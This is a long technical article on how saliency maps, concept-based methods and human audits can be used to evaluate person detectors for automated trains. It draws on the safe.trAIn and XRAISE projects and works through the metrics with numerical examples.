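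The colours are another source of error. Software usually stretches each map so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red. If the values for a missed obstacle range from 0.02 to 0.05 and those for a clearly detected one from 0.1 to 0.8, the two maps can look equally strong. Padmanabhan and colleagues print the minimum and maximum beside each map, and someone reviewing missed obstacles would need these values too.

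People who appear very small in the image cause a further problem. If a box 2 pixels wide and 7 high moves sideways by one pixel, its IoU with the original position drops to 0.33. For a box 14 pixels wide and 49 high, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.87. At long range, the map may therefore mostly reflect one-pixel shifts in the box caused by the masks.

Petsiuk and colleagues write that gradient methods cannot explain a missed detection because they have no output to start from. This is true if no proposal matches the person. If a low-scoring proposal does, engineers can compute the gradient of its score, but they again have to choose the proposal. Both gradient methods and D-RISE need access to the detector's low-scoring proposals. If a supplier's software outputs only the final detections, the map for a missed person may be empty for that reason alone.

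A good map of a miss doesn't explain why the score stayed too low. It may show that the visible head raised the score and that a bush did not, but only a test on an altered image can show whether the bush caused the miss. The method also works only on misses that somebody has already found and labelled, so it cannot warn a train in service.

### The overlap metric in safe.trAIn

A person can look at a few dozen maps but not at tens of thousands, so safe.trAIn included a saliency metric that turns each map into a number. As Meller and colleagues describe it, the software computes each pixel's attribution, or influence value, and then applies a threshold to separate salient pixels from the rest. The score is the IoU of the salient area and the labelled object.

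They write that saliency maps play a decisive role in the safety argument and in complying with regulations. But they describe the metric without naming an attribution method, threshold or measured score, so readers can't tell how much the maps contributed.

The score depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a person covers 200 pixels. With a low threshold, 300 pixels are salient and 150 of them lie on the person, so the score is 150 / (200 + 300 − 150) = 0.43. With a stricter threshold, 120 pixels are salient and 110 of them lie on the person, so the score rises to 110 / (200 + 120 − 110) = 0.52, although the model, the image and the attributions are the same. The last row of the table adds a very strict threshold that leaves only part of the head salient.

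| Threshold | Salient pixels | Of these, on the person | Overlap score | Share of the salient area on the person | Share of the person marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 150 | 0.43 | 50% | 75% |
| Strict | 120 | 110 | 0.52 | 92% | 55% |
| Very strict | 40 | 40 | 0.20 | 100% | 20% |

A team that chose the threshold after seeing the results could therefore raise the score without improving the detector. The last row also shows that a low score is not always a bad sign. A detector can sensibly recognise people by the head alone, but the metric lowers its score for every body pixel it does not use.

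High scores can be equally misleading. If the person wears a safety jacket that covers 90 pixels and the map marks only the jacket, the score is 90 / 200 = 0.45, slightly higher than in the table's first row. If the person fills half of a 400-pixel detection box, marking the whole box scores 0.50 without any saliency method. A reported score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score for marking the whole box.

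The threshold can also hide influence from the surroundings. Suppose each of the person's 200 pixels has an attribution of 1, while each of 100,000 background pixels has 0.01. Any threshold between the two values gives a perfect score of 1. Yet the background's attributions total 1,000 and the person's total 200, so the background accounts for five sixths of the whole. For methods such as LRP, whose attributions add up to the output, engineers should also report the share of the total attribution that lies on the person.

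### Does the map depend on the network?

Every score of this kind assumes that the map is faithful to the network. Researchers test this mainly by damaging the network or the image and checking whether the results change as they should.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random values, starting at the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps as before, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training.

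After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, and some of the maps still looked plausible. On a railway, a map of outlines would often fit a person well enough to get a decent overlap score.

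Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the tests for detectors. They combined three detectors with four methods (Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each). They judged the maps for 15 COCO images by criteria such as whether the maps still highlighted only the object after randomisation, with a maximum score of 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
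|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it works much like the plain gradient there. The method drops negative values only at a type of unit that this detector lacks. On Faster R-CNN, it produced a checkerboard pattern that remained when the detector's parameters were randomized.

The paper reports its results inconsistently. Its results section says that all the methods pass the randomisation test, but its conclusion says that SSD's maps are insensitive to it and that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The label test used only an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris. The ranking of the detectors is weak evidence because it rests on 15 images and judgements by eye. The better-supported finding is that the same method can behave differently on different detectors, so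 a result for one detector does not carry over to another. Petsiuk and colleagues also randomised their detector's parameters and report that the D-RISE maps became unintelligible, as they should.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network somehow. **Deletion and insertion** test whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that most affect the detector's score. Deletion removes pixels in order of saliency and records how fast the score falls. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first. Each test plots the score against the share of pixels removed or restored, and its result is the area under that curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

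If a detection has a confidence of 0.9 and the software deletes a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, the confidence might fall to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels deleted is then 0.21. If deleting pixels in random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.54, so the map has identified pixels that matter more than average.

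Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the class score with their similarity measure and ran both tests on YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images. They also counted how often the most salient pixel lay on the object's labelled outline.

| Method | Most salient pixel on the object | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 52% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
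| Grad-CAM | 42% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 85% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE has the best result in every column, but its lead over the gradient in the deletion test is tiny. The tests may also favour D-RISE because they work much as it does when it makes its maps, by covering parts of the image and using the same similarity measure.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the results of these tests depend on how many pixels the software changes at a time, what it replaces them with, and whether it tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one. All three choices also arise on a railway. For example, black pixels that replace a person can look like someone in dark clothes, and when the detector misses an obstacle, the predicted and correct answers differ by definition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation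 Faithfulness* (2026) deals with the wider problem that different criteria can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Engineers who choose the test afterwards may therefore find one that their method passes.

The deletion steps also have to be small when the person is far away. If each step deletes even 1 percent of an image with several million pixels, a person of 15 pixels disappears in the first step, and almost any map that marks the right spot would get the same excellent deletion score.

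### Can a map reveal a false cue that nobody suspects?

Saliency maps can expose a false cue when researchers know where to look. Petsiuk and colleagues placed a coloured dot at a corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in the COCO images and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On unaltered test images, its average precision for these two classes showed a relative drop of 11 to 13 percent. When they moved the dot to an empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. The average map for all hydrants also had a bright spot at the corner, which a developer might have noticed without knowing about the dot.

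A reviewer of a railway detector usually doesn't know which false cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds, and added a false cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85 percent of the answers to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10 percent.

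The researchers then compared the maps of the two kinds of network. When the researchers knew what the cue was and the test images contained it, the maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the images did not contain the cue, the maps could not reliably show that anything was wrong with the dependent network. Maps of normal networks also sometimes highlighted a cue the networks did not use, so a suspicious map can be a false alarm.

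In a blinded study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, none of the explanations helped people detect a cue they had not been told about. Saliency maps gave no clear benefit even to participants who had been warned about the cue.

This makes saliency maps poorly suited to detecting the suspected face-blur problem in railway data, because a blurred face is as hard to see in a map as a blurred background. If a test set contains no blurred faces, all the maps may look normal.

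*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown false cues. It compares the explanations of networks that depend on a cue with those of networks that do not. This comparison can show that the explanations contain a trace of the cue, but an engineer with a single detector has no network without the cue to compare it with, and would have to suspect the cue before training one. Fel's results fit both papers, since he found that saliency maps are sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. An open railway line, with its changing light and background, is closer to a complex setting.

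The studies by Adebayo and colleagues examined unknown cues only in classifiers. A detector's boxes might make some cues easier to find, because highlighting far outside a box is conspicuous. They would not help with cues inside the box, such as a jacket or a blurred face.

### Which claims a good overlap score supports

Suppose a team fixes the method and threshold in advance and gets a high average score on independent images. The table shows how far that result supports claims a safety case might make.

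| Claim | Support from a good overlap score |
|---|---|
| The salient pixels lie mostly on the labelled people | Direct support, for detections like those tested and for this method and threshold |
| The detector actually relies on those pixels | Only if the method has also passed randomisation and deletion tests on this detector |
| The detector does not use the surroundings | Weak support, because the threshold can remove widespread faint influence |
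| The detector responds to the human figure | No support without further tests, because jackets and blurred faces lie on the person too |
| The detector misses at most 1 percent of obstacles | None |

The last claim fails because the score normally covers only people the detector has found. Suppose one detector finds 50 of 100 people with an average score of 0.6, and another finds all 100 with an average of 0.5, because the difficult cases lower its average. The first detector would score higher despite missing half the people. A safety case that reports an overlap score therefore also has to report recall on the same images alongside it.

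## Which other explanations can show what a saliency map cannot?

Unlike saliency maps, other methods can show which groups of people a detector misses most often, which patterns it responds to, and which operating conditions are missing from its data. Engineers still have to test whether a suspected cause explains a miss.

The safe.trAIn partners started with very few metrics for explainability. Fraunhofer's project team shortlisted four more methods and asked the partners in an anonymous survey which would help the safety argument most. Like saliency maps, three of them (Grad-CAM, SHAP and CLRP, a variant of LRP that makes a separate heatmap for each class) assign influence to parts of the input. The fourth, the soft decision tree, turns a network's behaviour into rules that a person can read. The team warned that a tree performs clearly worse than the network it replaces, and that extracting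 rules does not scale well to complex networks.

### Which people does the detector miss most often?

Semantic Performance Discrepancy is a Fraunhofer metric that searches test data for groups of people on whom a detector does badly. It has four steps:

1. Engineers cut every labelled person out of the test images.
2. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, compares each cut-out with descriptions based on the operational design domain (ODD), such as "a person wearing a red jacket". It chooses the best match for each property. Several phrasings per property make the choice more reliable, and the software discards uncertain answers.
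3. The software combines these properties with the detector's result for the same person.
4. An algorithm called SliceLine looks for groups with poor results, using combinations of up to four properties.

In its original form, SliceLine scores a group by its average error and its size:

score = α × (error in the group / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (all people / people in the group − 1)

Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of 1,000 people, and α is 0.95. A group of 50 people with a miss rate of 40 percent scores 1.9. A group of five people scores −1.4 even if the detector misses all of them. The scoring keeps tiny groups from filling the top of the list, but people lying on the track may be one of those groups. Engineers should therefore also directly check the groups they consider dangerous to miss.

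Fraunhofer's team applied the metric to safe.trAIn's larger person detector, using images from RailSem19. The team identified the five weakest groups and recorded each group's size, miss rate and average drop in performance. In a separate comparison on celebrity portraits, some competing methods found groups with larger drops. The team preferred its own metric because engineers can relate its groups directly to the ODD.

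CLIP saves engineers from describing thousands of people by hand, but it did considerably worse on real images than on artificial ones, where it did well. On real images it still recognised age and gender fairly well, but it was least reliable for clothing texture, accessories and posture, which include some of the properties that matter most on a railway.

Such errors can hide a serious weakness in the detector. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people are lying down, and the detector misses 90 percent of them but only 10 percent of the others. CLIP recognises 12 of the 20 and wrongly describes 49 of the other 980 as lying down. The detector then misses about 16 of the 61 people in the "lying" group, or 26 percent, which is only about twice its overall miss rate of 11.6 percent. Fraunhofer's method includes a human check of CLIP's descriptions, so engineers can estimate such errors and correct for them.

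The search will also flag some groups as weak by chance, because ten properties with three values each form 20,685 possible groups defined by up to four properties. Engineers should confirm a weak group on new images.

Confirming a weakness does not identify its cause. If the detector misses more children than adults, the reason may be the children's clothes, posture or smaller size in the image. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would show how much of the difference is due to size.

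### How thoroughly have people looked for weaknesses?

An analyst can investigate such groups in ScrutinAI, a tool that Fraunhofer IKS credits to its sister institute IAIS. The tool displays images, detection boxes and the properties of each person in linked charts. If the analyst suspects a problem with children, for example, they can select the children, see the miss rate and open individual images.

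Fraunhofer's project team used ScrutinAI to examine the development version of the person detector that found only 849 of 4,995 people. They saw that it sometimes detected one person but missed another standing next to them, and that in some scenes it found nobody. It also raised false alarms on railway equipment, which the team attributes to false correlations.

Some of the 69 false alarms had a different cause. The annotators and the detector drew their boxes in different styles, so a correct detection could fit its label too poorly to count. The software may then record both a false alarm and a miss for the same person. But even if this happened in all 69 cases, the detector would have found only 918 people, or 18 percent instead of 17.

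The team also suggested excluding inner-city areas from the ODD because the detector did badly there. This would severely restrict a regional train, since many of its stations are in towns.

**Visual inspection coverage** turns the analysts' work into a number for the safety case:

coverage = hours that analysts spent / hours that experts expected them to need

If the analysts find an unacceptable weakness, the value is 0 regardless of the hours, as it was for the detector above. This rule prevents a team from claiming credit for time spent on a detector with known faults.

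The coverage metric compares the time analysts spend with the time experts expect, so it does not measure how much of the data people have examined. If experts expect 40 hours and analysts find nothing unacceptable in 30, the coverage is 0.75, whether they looked at all 4,995 people, which would take about 14 hours at ten seconds each, or at the same hundred people repeatedly. A careless analyst who finds nothing also scores as well as a careful one, so an assessor would need to know which groups and images the analysts examined.

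### Do the specified conditions occur in the data?

Neither tool can reveal a weakness in a group that is missing from the test images. For example, the recordings from safe.trAIn's test site showed only two people, which Fraunhofer's team considered too little variety for testing a person detector.

Fraunhofer's ODD Workbench helps engineers find such gaps. They describe the ODD in a structured vocabulary and link a dataset's labels to it. The software then shows where the two overlap and which conditions have no matching label. The University of Magdeburg's final report on the project describes related work on adding information such as weather, visibility and track section to datasets.

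Checking conditions one at a time can be misleading. Suppose an ODD includes four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five postures. Five recordings can cover all 12 conditions but only five of the 60 combinations. They might include snow, night and a person lying down without showing someone lying in the snow at night.

The project also had a metric, ODD concept coverage, which Meller and colleagues list under explainability rather than data quality. Fraunhofer's team describes it only as a gradient-based method, like Grad-CAM, that needs concepts defined in advance. Since a gradient-based method requires a trained network, the metric presumably measures how the network responds to conditions in the ODD, not just whether they occur in the data.

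One common way to measure such a reaction is to collect images with and without a concept, such as snow, and find the direction v in the network's internal values that separates them. The sensitivity of the output S is then

sensitivity = ∇S(h) · v

where h stands for the internal values for one image. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.08, so a small shift towards "snow" would slightly raise the score. This could reveal a detector that becomes less confident of people in snow. It would not show how many of them the detector misses.

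### What pattern did the detector respond to?

Concept-based explanations show what a network has learned, usually through example image patches. They could help engineers tell whether a detector responded to the shape of a torso or to the orange cloth of a safety jacket.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP in this way. It typically treats each feature map in a hidden layer as a possible concept:

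1. The software distributes the output backwards to the hidden layer, as in LRP, and adds up the relevance of each feature map.
2. An engineer selects a feature map with a high total. The software sets the relevance of the others in that layer to zero and continues backwards, which produces a heatmap for the selected feature map alone.
3. The software searches a collection of images for the patches in which this feature map contributed most. The engineer looks at them and works out what they have in common.

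Suppose a detection has a score of 0.9, of which 0.45 comes from a feature map whose patches show heads, 0.30 from one whose patches show orange cloth, and 0.15 from one whose patches show the edge of the ballast. An ordinary LRP map adds these contributions together, whereas CRP separates them and suggests that a third of the score depends on orange cloth.

The concepts don't need labels in advance, but a person has to interpret the patches. If they all show orange jackets, the network may be responding to the colour, the reflective stripes or the upright torso. Recolouring the jackets would show whether the colour matters. A single feature map can also respond to several unrelated patterns.

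To explain a miss, engineers again have to choose a low-scoring proposal for the missed person, which they could then compare with successful detections. If the feature map for legs contributes strongly when people stand but hardly at all when they lie down, the engineers have a specific hypothesis to test. The 20 metrics that Meller and colleagues list for safe.trAIn do not include CRP. Railway studies of how people read concept-based explanations do not test whether CRP finds the causes of missed obstacles.

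Engineers can also choose the concepts to look for themselves. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) describes small models that locate human body parts in a network's internal values. The researchers used them to check whether the network represents arms and legs in a similar way, and whether its representation favours one size of person. The size check would be useful on a railway, where the same person may be 7 or 300 pixels tall. But the method needs labelled body parts, and annotators can hardly mark an arm on a person as small as 7 pixels.

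*Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, 2023) uses body parts to check the output of object detectors for road scenes. Software cuts out each detected person and checks whether concepts such as "arm" and "leg" match the detection. This can expose a false alarm, but it cannot find a missed person because it only checks what the detector has already found.

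The University of Magdeburg combined a network with logical rules that people can read and extend. At runtime, the rules check whether an input is consistent with what is known about the training domain. When an input breaks a rule, engineers can see the reason for the alarm, which they could not get from a measure of how unfamiliar the input is. But if the rules rely on what the network recognised, the network may miss a person without any rule being broken.

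### Can a network explain itself through examples?

A part-prototype network makes example patches part of its calculation. In ProtoPNet, a well-known design, ordinary network layers first turn the image into a grid of descriptions. The network compares each cell with stored prototypes, which come from patches of training images, and keeps the best match for each prototype. With d² as the squared distance between a cell and a prototype, and ε as a very small number, the similarity is

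similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

If ε is 0.0001, a distance d² of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a head prototype scores 2.4, a leg prototype scores 0.7 and both have a weight of 1, together they add 3.1 to the score for the class "person".

The comparison with examples is therefore faithful in the sense that it produces the score. An engineer can still misunderstand it, because two patches with similar descriptions in the network may share a colour or texture, while the engineer assumes they match in shape.

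*Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks*, a February 2026 conference paper, applies ProtoPNet to obstacles and pedestrians in OSDaR23. The researchers report that carefully chosen data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) improved precision, recall and F1 score, and they describe the resulting prototypes as visually robust.

Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall:

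F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A network with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. A network with the two values swapped has the same F1 but would miss far fewer people, so a safety case needs the recall separately. The reported improvement also concerns the training method. Showing whether ProtoPNet is as accurate as an ordinary classifier would take a comparison of the two on the same images.

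The study deals with classification, in which the network names the object in an image but does not search a whole scene for it. On a train, another component would first have to find the object. If that component finds 90 percent of people and the classifier recognises 95 percent of those, the combined recall is 85.5 percent. The prototypes could help explain the classifier's errors, but not why the first component missed someone.

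### Does a reason in words match how the model reached its answer?

Large multimodal models process images and text and can give reasons in sentences. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such models on views from the driver's cab, with 20,000 question-and-answer pairs about 10,000 still images and 1,168 about 584 video clips. A model has to describe what is visible, reason about it, plan an action and give a short final answer.

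The model Qwen-VL-Max generated the questions and the reference reasoning. The researchers reviewed all the video pairs by hand but only 1,000 of the still-image pairs, and more than 95 percent of those 1,000 passed. If nearly 5 percent of all the still-image pairs are faulty, that could be almost 1,000 pairs. Another model, Qwen3-Max, compares each tested model's reasoning with the reference and grades it on 12 aspects.

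The clips come from RailGoerl24, where the train always moved away from the actors. Unless the researchers played them in reverse, the clips are a weak test of whether a model can anticipate a collision.

Zhang and colleagues also built a system that separates detection from reasoning. A small detector lists the objects, a second module records their movement, and a large model then reasons about the scene. They report gains of up to ten points on their evaluation metrics. If the system advises the train to proceed when a person is on the track, the list can help show whether the detector missed the person or the error happened later.

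The written reason is less useful as evidence because it need not match the process that produced the answer. For example, a model may have learned that images of platforms usually go with "reduce speed". It could give that answer and mention a person on the platform only because similar answers often do. The grading would not reveal this, since it compares the model's text with another text. If the model writes its reasons before the answer, they can influence the answer but may not.

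Engineers can test whether the model's answer depends on the person in the image by removing the person and checking whether the answer changes. They can also replace the model's sentence about the person with "the track is clear" and let it continue. If 90 of 100 answers stay the same after this replacement, the written observation had little influence on them. When a model misses a person, it may write only that the track is clear, which does not explain the miss.

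### Comparing the methods

There is no established procedure for deciding how many such metrics are enough. Fraunhofer's team also had no thresholds for its metrics, so it could only judge their contribution to the safety case qualitatively.

Engineers looking for the causes of misses could begin with Semantic Performance Discrepancy or ScrutinAI, because both use a record of the people the detector missed. CRP may then indicate which pattern was absent or too weak, and engineers can test this with an altered image.

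| Method | Question it answers | Labels needed | Use for finding causes of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Performance Discrepancy | Which groups does the detector miss most often? | Boxes around people; CLIP adds their properties, and people check them | Good for finding patterns, but not proof of a cause |
| ScrutinAI | Is an analyst's suspicion about a group correct? | Boxes and properties of each person | Good, but depends on the analyst |
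| Visual inspection coverage | How long have analysts searched without finding an unacceptable weakness? | Same as ScrutinAI | None by itself |
| ODD Workbench | Which specified conditions have no matching label in the data? | Labels for the conditions, linked to the ODD | Indirect, by revealing gaps in the data |
| ODD concept coverage | Presumably, how does the network react to conditions in the ODD? | Concepts defined in advance | Unclear from the published description |
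| Concept relevance propagation | Which learned patterns contributed to an output? | None in advance, but people must interpret the patches | Possible if there is a weak proposal for the missed person |
| Part-prototype network | Which training patches does the object resemble? | A class for each object | Only for objects that another component has already found |
| Reasons in words | What reason accompanies the answer? | Reference answers for grading | Weak, unless the system also keeps a list of detected objects |

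## Can people judge a detector from highlighted images and explanations?

People notice when a detector misses someone in an image, but they are much worse at judging whether an AI relies on the right features. In railway experiments, lay participants gave clearly lower scores to a detector that overlooked people, but hardly changed their scores when explanations suggested that an AI had used the background of an image to decide whether a scene was dangerous.

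Most of the railway evidence comes from XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations), a project at TU Dresden that Germany's Federal Railway Authority is funding from 2024 to 2026. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), the project's researchers work with AI and railway experts to find out how explanations can improve the safety evaluation of AI. No final report appears to be public as of October 2026. The results so far include a literature review and several experiments, led by the engineering psychologist Romy Müller.

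### When saliency maps help people

Users often say they trust an AI more when they see saliency maps, but they do not necessarily work better with it. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, therefore reviewed only studies that measured performance, such as how often people correctly predicted an AI's answer. The review covers 68 studies from 52 publications, found in a search in February 2024.

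In 47 of these studies, researchers compared performance with and without saliency maps. Performance was better with the maps in 26 studies, worse in 14 and no different in 33. Maps can help in one condition of a study and make no difference in another, so these counts add up to more than 47 and do not measure how often a map helps.

The results depended mainly on the task:

| Task | Effect of saliency maps | Similar task on a railway |
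|---|---|---|
| Find out whether an AI relies on a false cue | Mostly helpful | Check whether a detector depends on safety jackets |
| Learn how an AI correctly tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Helpful | Learn which features a detector uses when it succeeds |
| Understand why an AI confuses two similar species of fox | No help | Find out why a detector takes a signal for a person |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit | Decide whether a clearly visible shape is a person |
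| Classify difficult images, such as X-rays or sonar images of mines | Mostly no help | Decide whether a dark shape on the ballast is a person |
| Learn a difficult classification, with maps as feedback | Helpful | Train staff to recognise unusual obstacles |

Müller's explanation for this pattern is that a map shows where the AI found something important but not what it recognised there. If a network relies on a caption in the corner of an image, people can see this from the highlighted location. But if it confuses two foxes, the map highlights the same animal whether the answer is right or wrong.

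An assessor has to judge the AI rather than classify images, and the review reports more favourable results for maps in such tasks. Maps helped people judge networks that had learned false cues, but not networks with labelling errors, damaged parameters or unfamiliar kinds of input. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and look only at the AI's answers. safe.trAIn lists inaccurate labels and unfamiliar scenes among its AI safety concerns, so an assessor would need other evidence for them.

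Even for false cues, the evidence is mixed. Müller cites eight publications as evidence of a benefit, but in one of them, the 2022 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, none of the explanations helped participants find a cue nobody had told them about. Müller also notes that in their experiments, participants shown saliency maps became less willing to recommend a biased AI but did not reject it completely.

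**False reassurance.** People tend to assume that an AI is right when its saliency map highlights a sensible area. In several studies, these maps made participants agree more often with wrong answers. They also led doctors to diagnose a disease in healthy patients. Deliberately distorted maps often made little difference to performance. In one study, well-placed maps made people accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. An assessor who sees a person neatly highlighted in red could conclude too quickly that the detector works.

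Professional AI developers reported that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a network uses. But some stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent problem in a few examples, even though they did not know how much of the dataset it affected.

Few of the reviewed studies separated misses from false alarms, so they provide little evidence of how well people judge maps of missed objects, a gap that matters on a railway. At least 62 percent of the studies used lay participants, and only 53 percent reported statistical tests of performance.

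### Three simulated audits of a person detector

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments that simulated the audit of a detector. Each had a different group of 33 participants from a university participant pool, with an average age of about 28.

The participants rated 48 sequences of ten still images. The images came from OSDaR23 and RailGoerl24 and showed 1 to 15 people near railway tracks. Each original image appeared beside a copy with a red ellipse over every person the AI had supposedly detected. For each image, participants answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100. After rating all ten images, they watched the sequence again, rated it as a whole and explained their rating in writing.

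Müller placed the ellipses by hand instead of using a real AI, so the same images could be shown with mistakes to some participants and without them to others. An instruction video told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess risks, such as whether someone might step onto the track.

In Experiment 1, the detector made no errors in a third of the sequences. In another third it made plausible misses, where the person was small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In the rest it made implausible misses, where the person was clearly visible. Müller replaced the implausible misses with false alarms in Experiment 2 and with a combination of plausible misses and false alarms in Experiment 3.

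| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Plausible misses | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Implausible misses | 53.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| False alarms | Not tested | 78.8 | Not tested |
| Plausible misses and false alarms | Not tested | Not tested | 65.1 |

Participants judged misses strictly even when they could barely see the person themselves. In Experiment 1, plausible misses scored 28.8 points lower than perfect detection, and implausible misses scored only another 12.3 points lower. Plausible misses scored only about 70 even when the person was hardest to see.

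The position of the missed person had a much larger effect. The table shows the ratings for plausible misses. "Inside" means the train would hit the person if it passed. Distances are measured from the camera.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, under 40 m | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| Inside, 40 to 80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Inside, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | 67.7 |
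| Outside, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Outside, 40 to 80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Outside, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

In Experiment 1, ratings for the best and worst positions differed by 45.6 points, although the instructions said not to assess danger. Ratings for implausible misses were about 45 inside the train's path and 65 outside it, and distance made no significant difference.

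**How long a miss lasted.** Participants were more lenient only when a miss was very brief. In Experiment 1, their average score was 68.9 when the detector missed someone in two of the ten images, 55.5 when it missed them in three, and 57.8 when it missed them in all ten. They therefore scored a detector that lost someone in three images about as low as one that never found them. On a train, the difference between these failures could determine whether it brakes, because the fusion stage can bridge a short gap in the detections but has nothing to track if no sensor ever detects the person.

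Participants rated whole sequences lower than the average of their ratings for the individual images. In Experiment 1, the image averages were 74.5 for plausible misses and 69.0 for implausible ones, compared with 66.2 and 53.9 for the sequences. For example, someone who rates eight images at 95 and two at 20 has an average of 80, but may give the sequence only 65 if the two failures dominate their overall impression. An audit report that includes a mean rating therefore also has to explain how the auditors arrived at it.

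Rating a whole sequence of images may be closer to how a train uses the detector, since the decision to brake depends on several images. But a strict overall rating is not necessarily correct, because missing an obstacle in two images may be harmless early in the approach and serious just before the last point where the train can stop in time.

In Experiment 2, the AI also raised false alarms by highlighting objects such as safety vests, posters of people and parts of the railway infrastructure. Participants scored these false alarms 13.5 points higher than misses. Most of that difference came from missed people in the train's path. When Müller compared only people and objects outside the path, misses scored lower than false alarms within 40 m, but there was no significant difference beyond 40 m.

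Only two of the 48 sequences contained a falsely highlighted object inside the train's path. Such false alarms matter most in operation because they would make a train brake needlessly, while the system could ignore a poster beside the track if its track recognition worked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people would judge false alarms inside the train's path.

Some participants even said that the AI should mark a pram or a car as a person because someone might be inside, although Müller had defined such detections as false alarms. A human driver could sensibly react in the same way, but in a test of person detection this reasoning makes it unclear which answers are correct.

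In Experiment 3, adding false alarms to misses lowered the rating by only 6.4 points. In Experiment 2, false alarms alone lowered it by 16.3 points compared with perfect detection. If auditors give a detector one overall score, a serious miss can therefore hide much of the effect of its false alarms. A safety case avoids this problem if it reports recall and the rate of false alarms separately.

The published figures leave some doubt about Müller's conclusion that the other mistakes in an experiment did not affect how people rated plausible misses. The average rating for plausible misses was 65.3 in Experiment 2 and 71.5 in Experiment 3, although the images and highlights were the same. This difference is about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce between two groups of 33. Participants may have become more lenient because they also saw sequences with two kinds of mistake.

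Participants scored perfect detection at about 95, whether there was one person or fifteen. Many started from the maximum and subtracted points for mistakes, so they could not reward an unusually difficult detection. In Experiment 1, participants praised the AI for highlighting people they could not see themselves. They apparently assumed that someone was there, even though a mark on an indistinct dot could also be a false alarm.

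### Is it a mistake to give danger extra weight?

Müller suggests that participants who were asked how well the AI detected people instead rated how well it would help to avoid a collision.

When assessing the detector alone, it is an error to judge a miss by whether the person was on the track or beside it, because a separate component works out who is in the train's path. An assessor who marks the detector down because a missed person was on the track may count the danger twice, once for the detector and again for the whole system. Being lenient about misses beside the track is riskier, because a child standing there may step onto it a few seconds later.

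A claim about the whole train, however, has to take into account how much danger each missed person is in. Suppose a test includes 100 people, 20 of them in the train's path. One detector misses five people who are well away from the track, and another misses five who are in the train's path. Both have a recall of 95 percent. But for people in the train's path, the first has a recall of 100 percent and the second only 75 percent, so an assessor should not rate them equally.

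The slides for safe.trAIn (2025) take this into account by judging hits and misses "against definition of safety functions". Under such a definition, failing to detect a person far from the track might not count as a miss. The participants' preference for detecting people in danger is therefore reasonable at system level, but their own sense of danger is a poor substitute for a written definition.

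One reason is that participants were more forgiving when the missed person was further away, which makes sense if the detector will have another chance to find them. But Müller put everyone beyond 80 m in the same group. A train decelerating at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 80 m only if it is travelling at about 38 km/h or less. At 120 km/h it needs about 790 m, so most of the distances at which detecting someone could prevent a collision fall into the group that participants judged most leniently.

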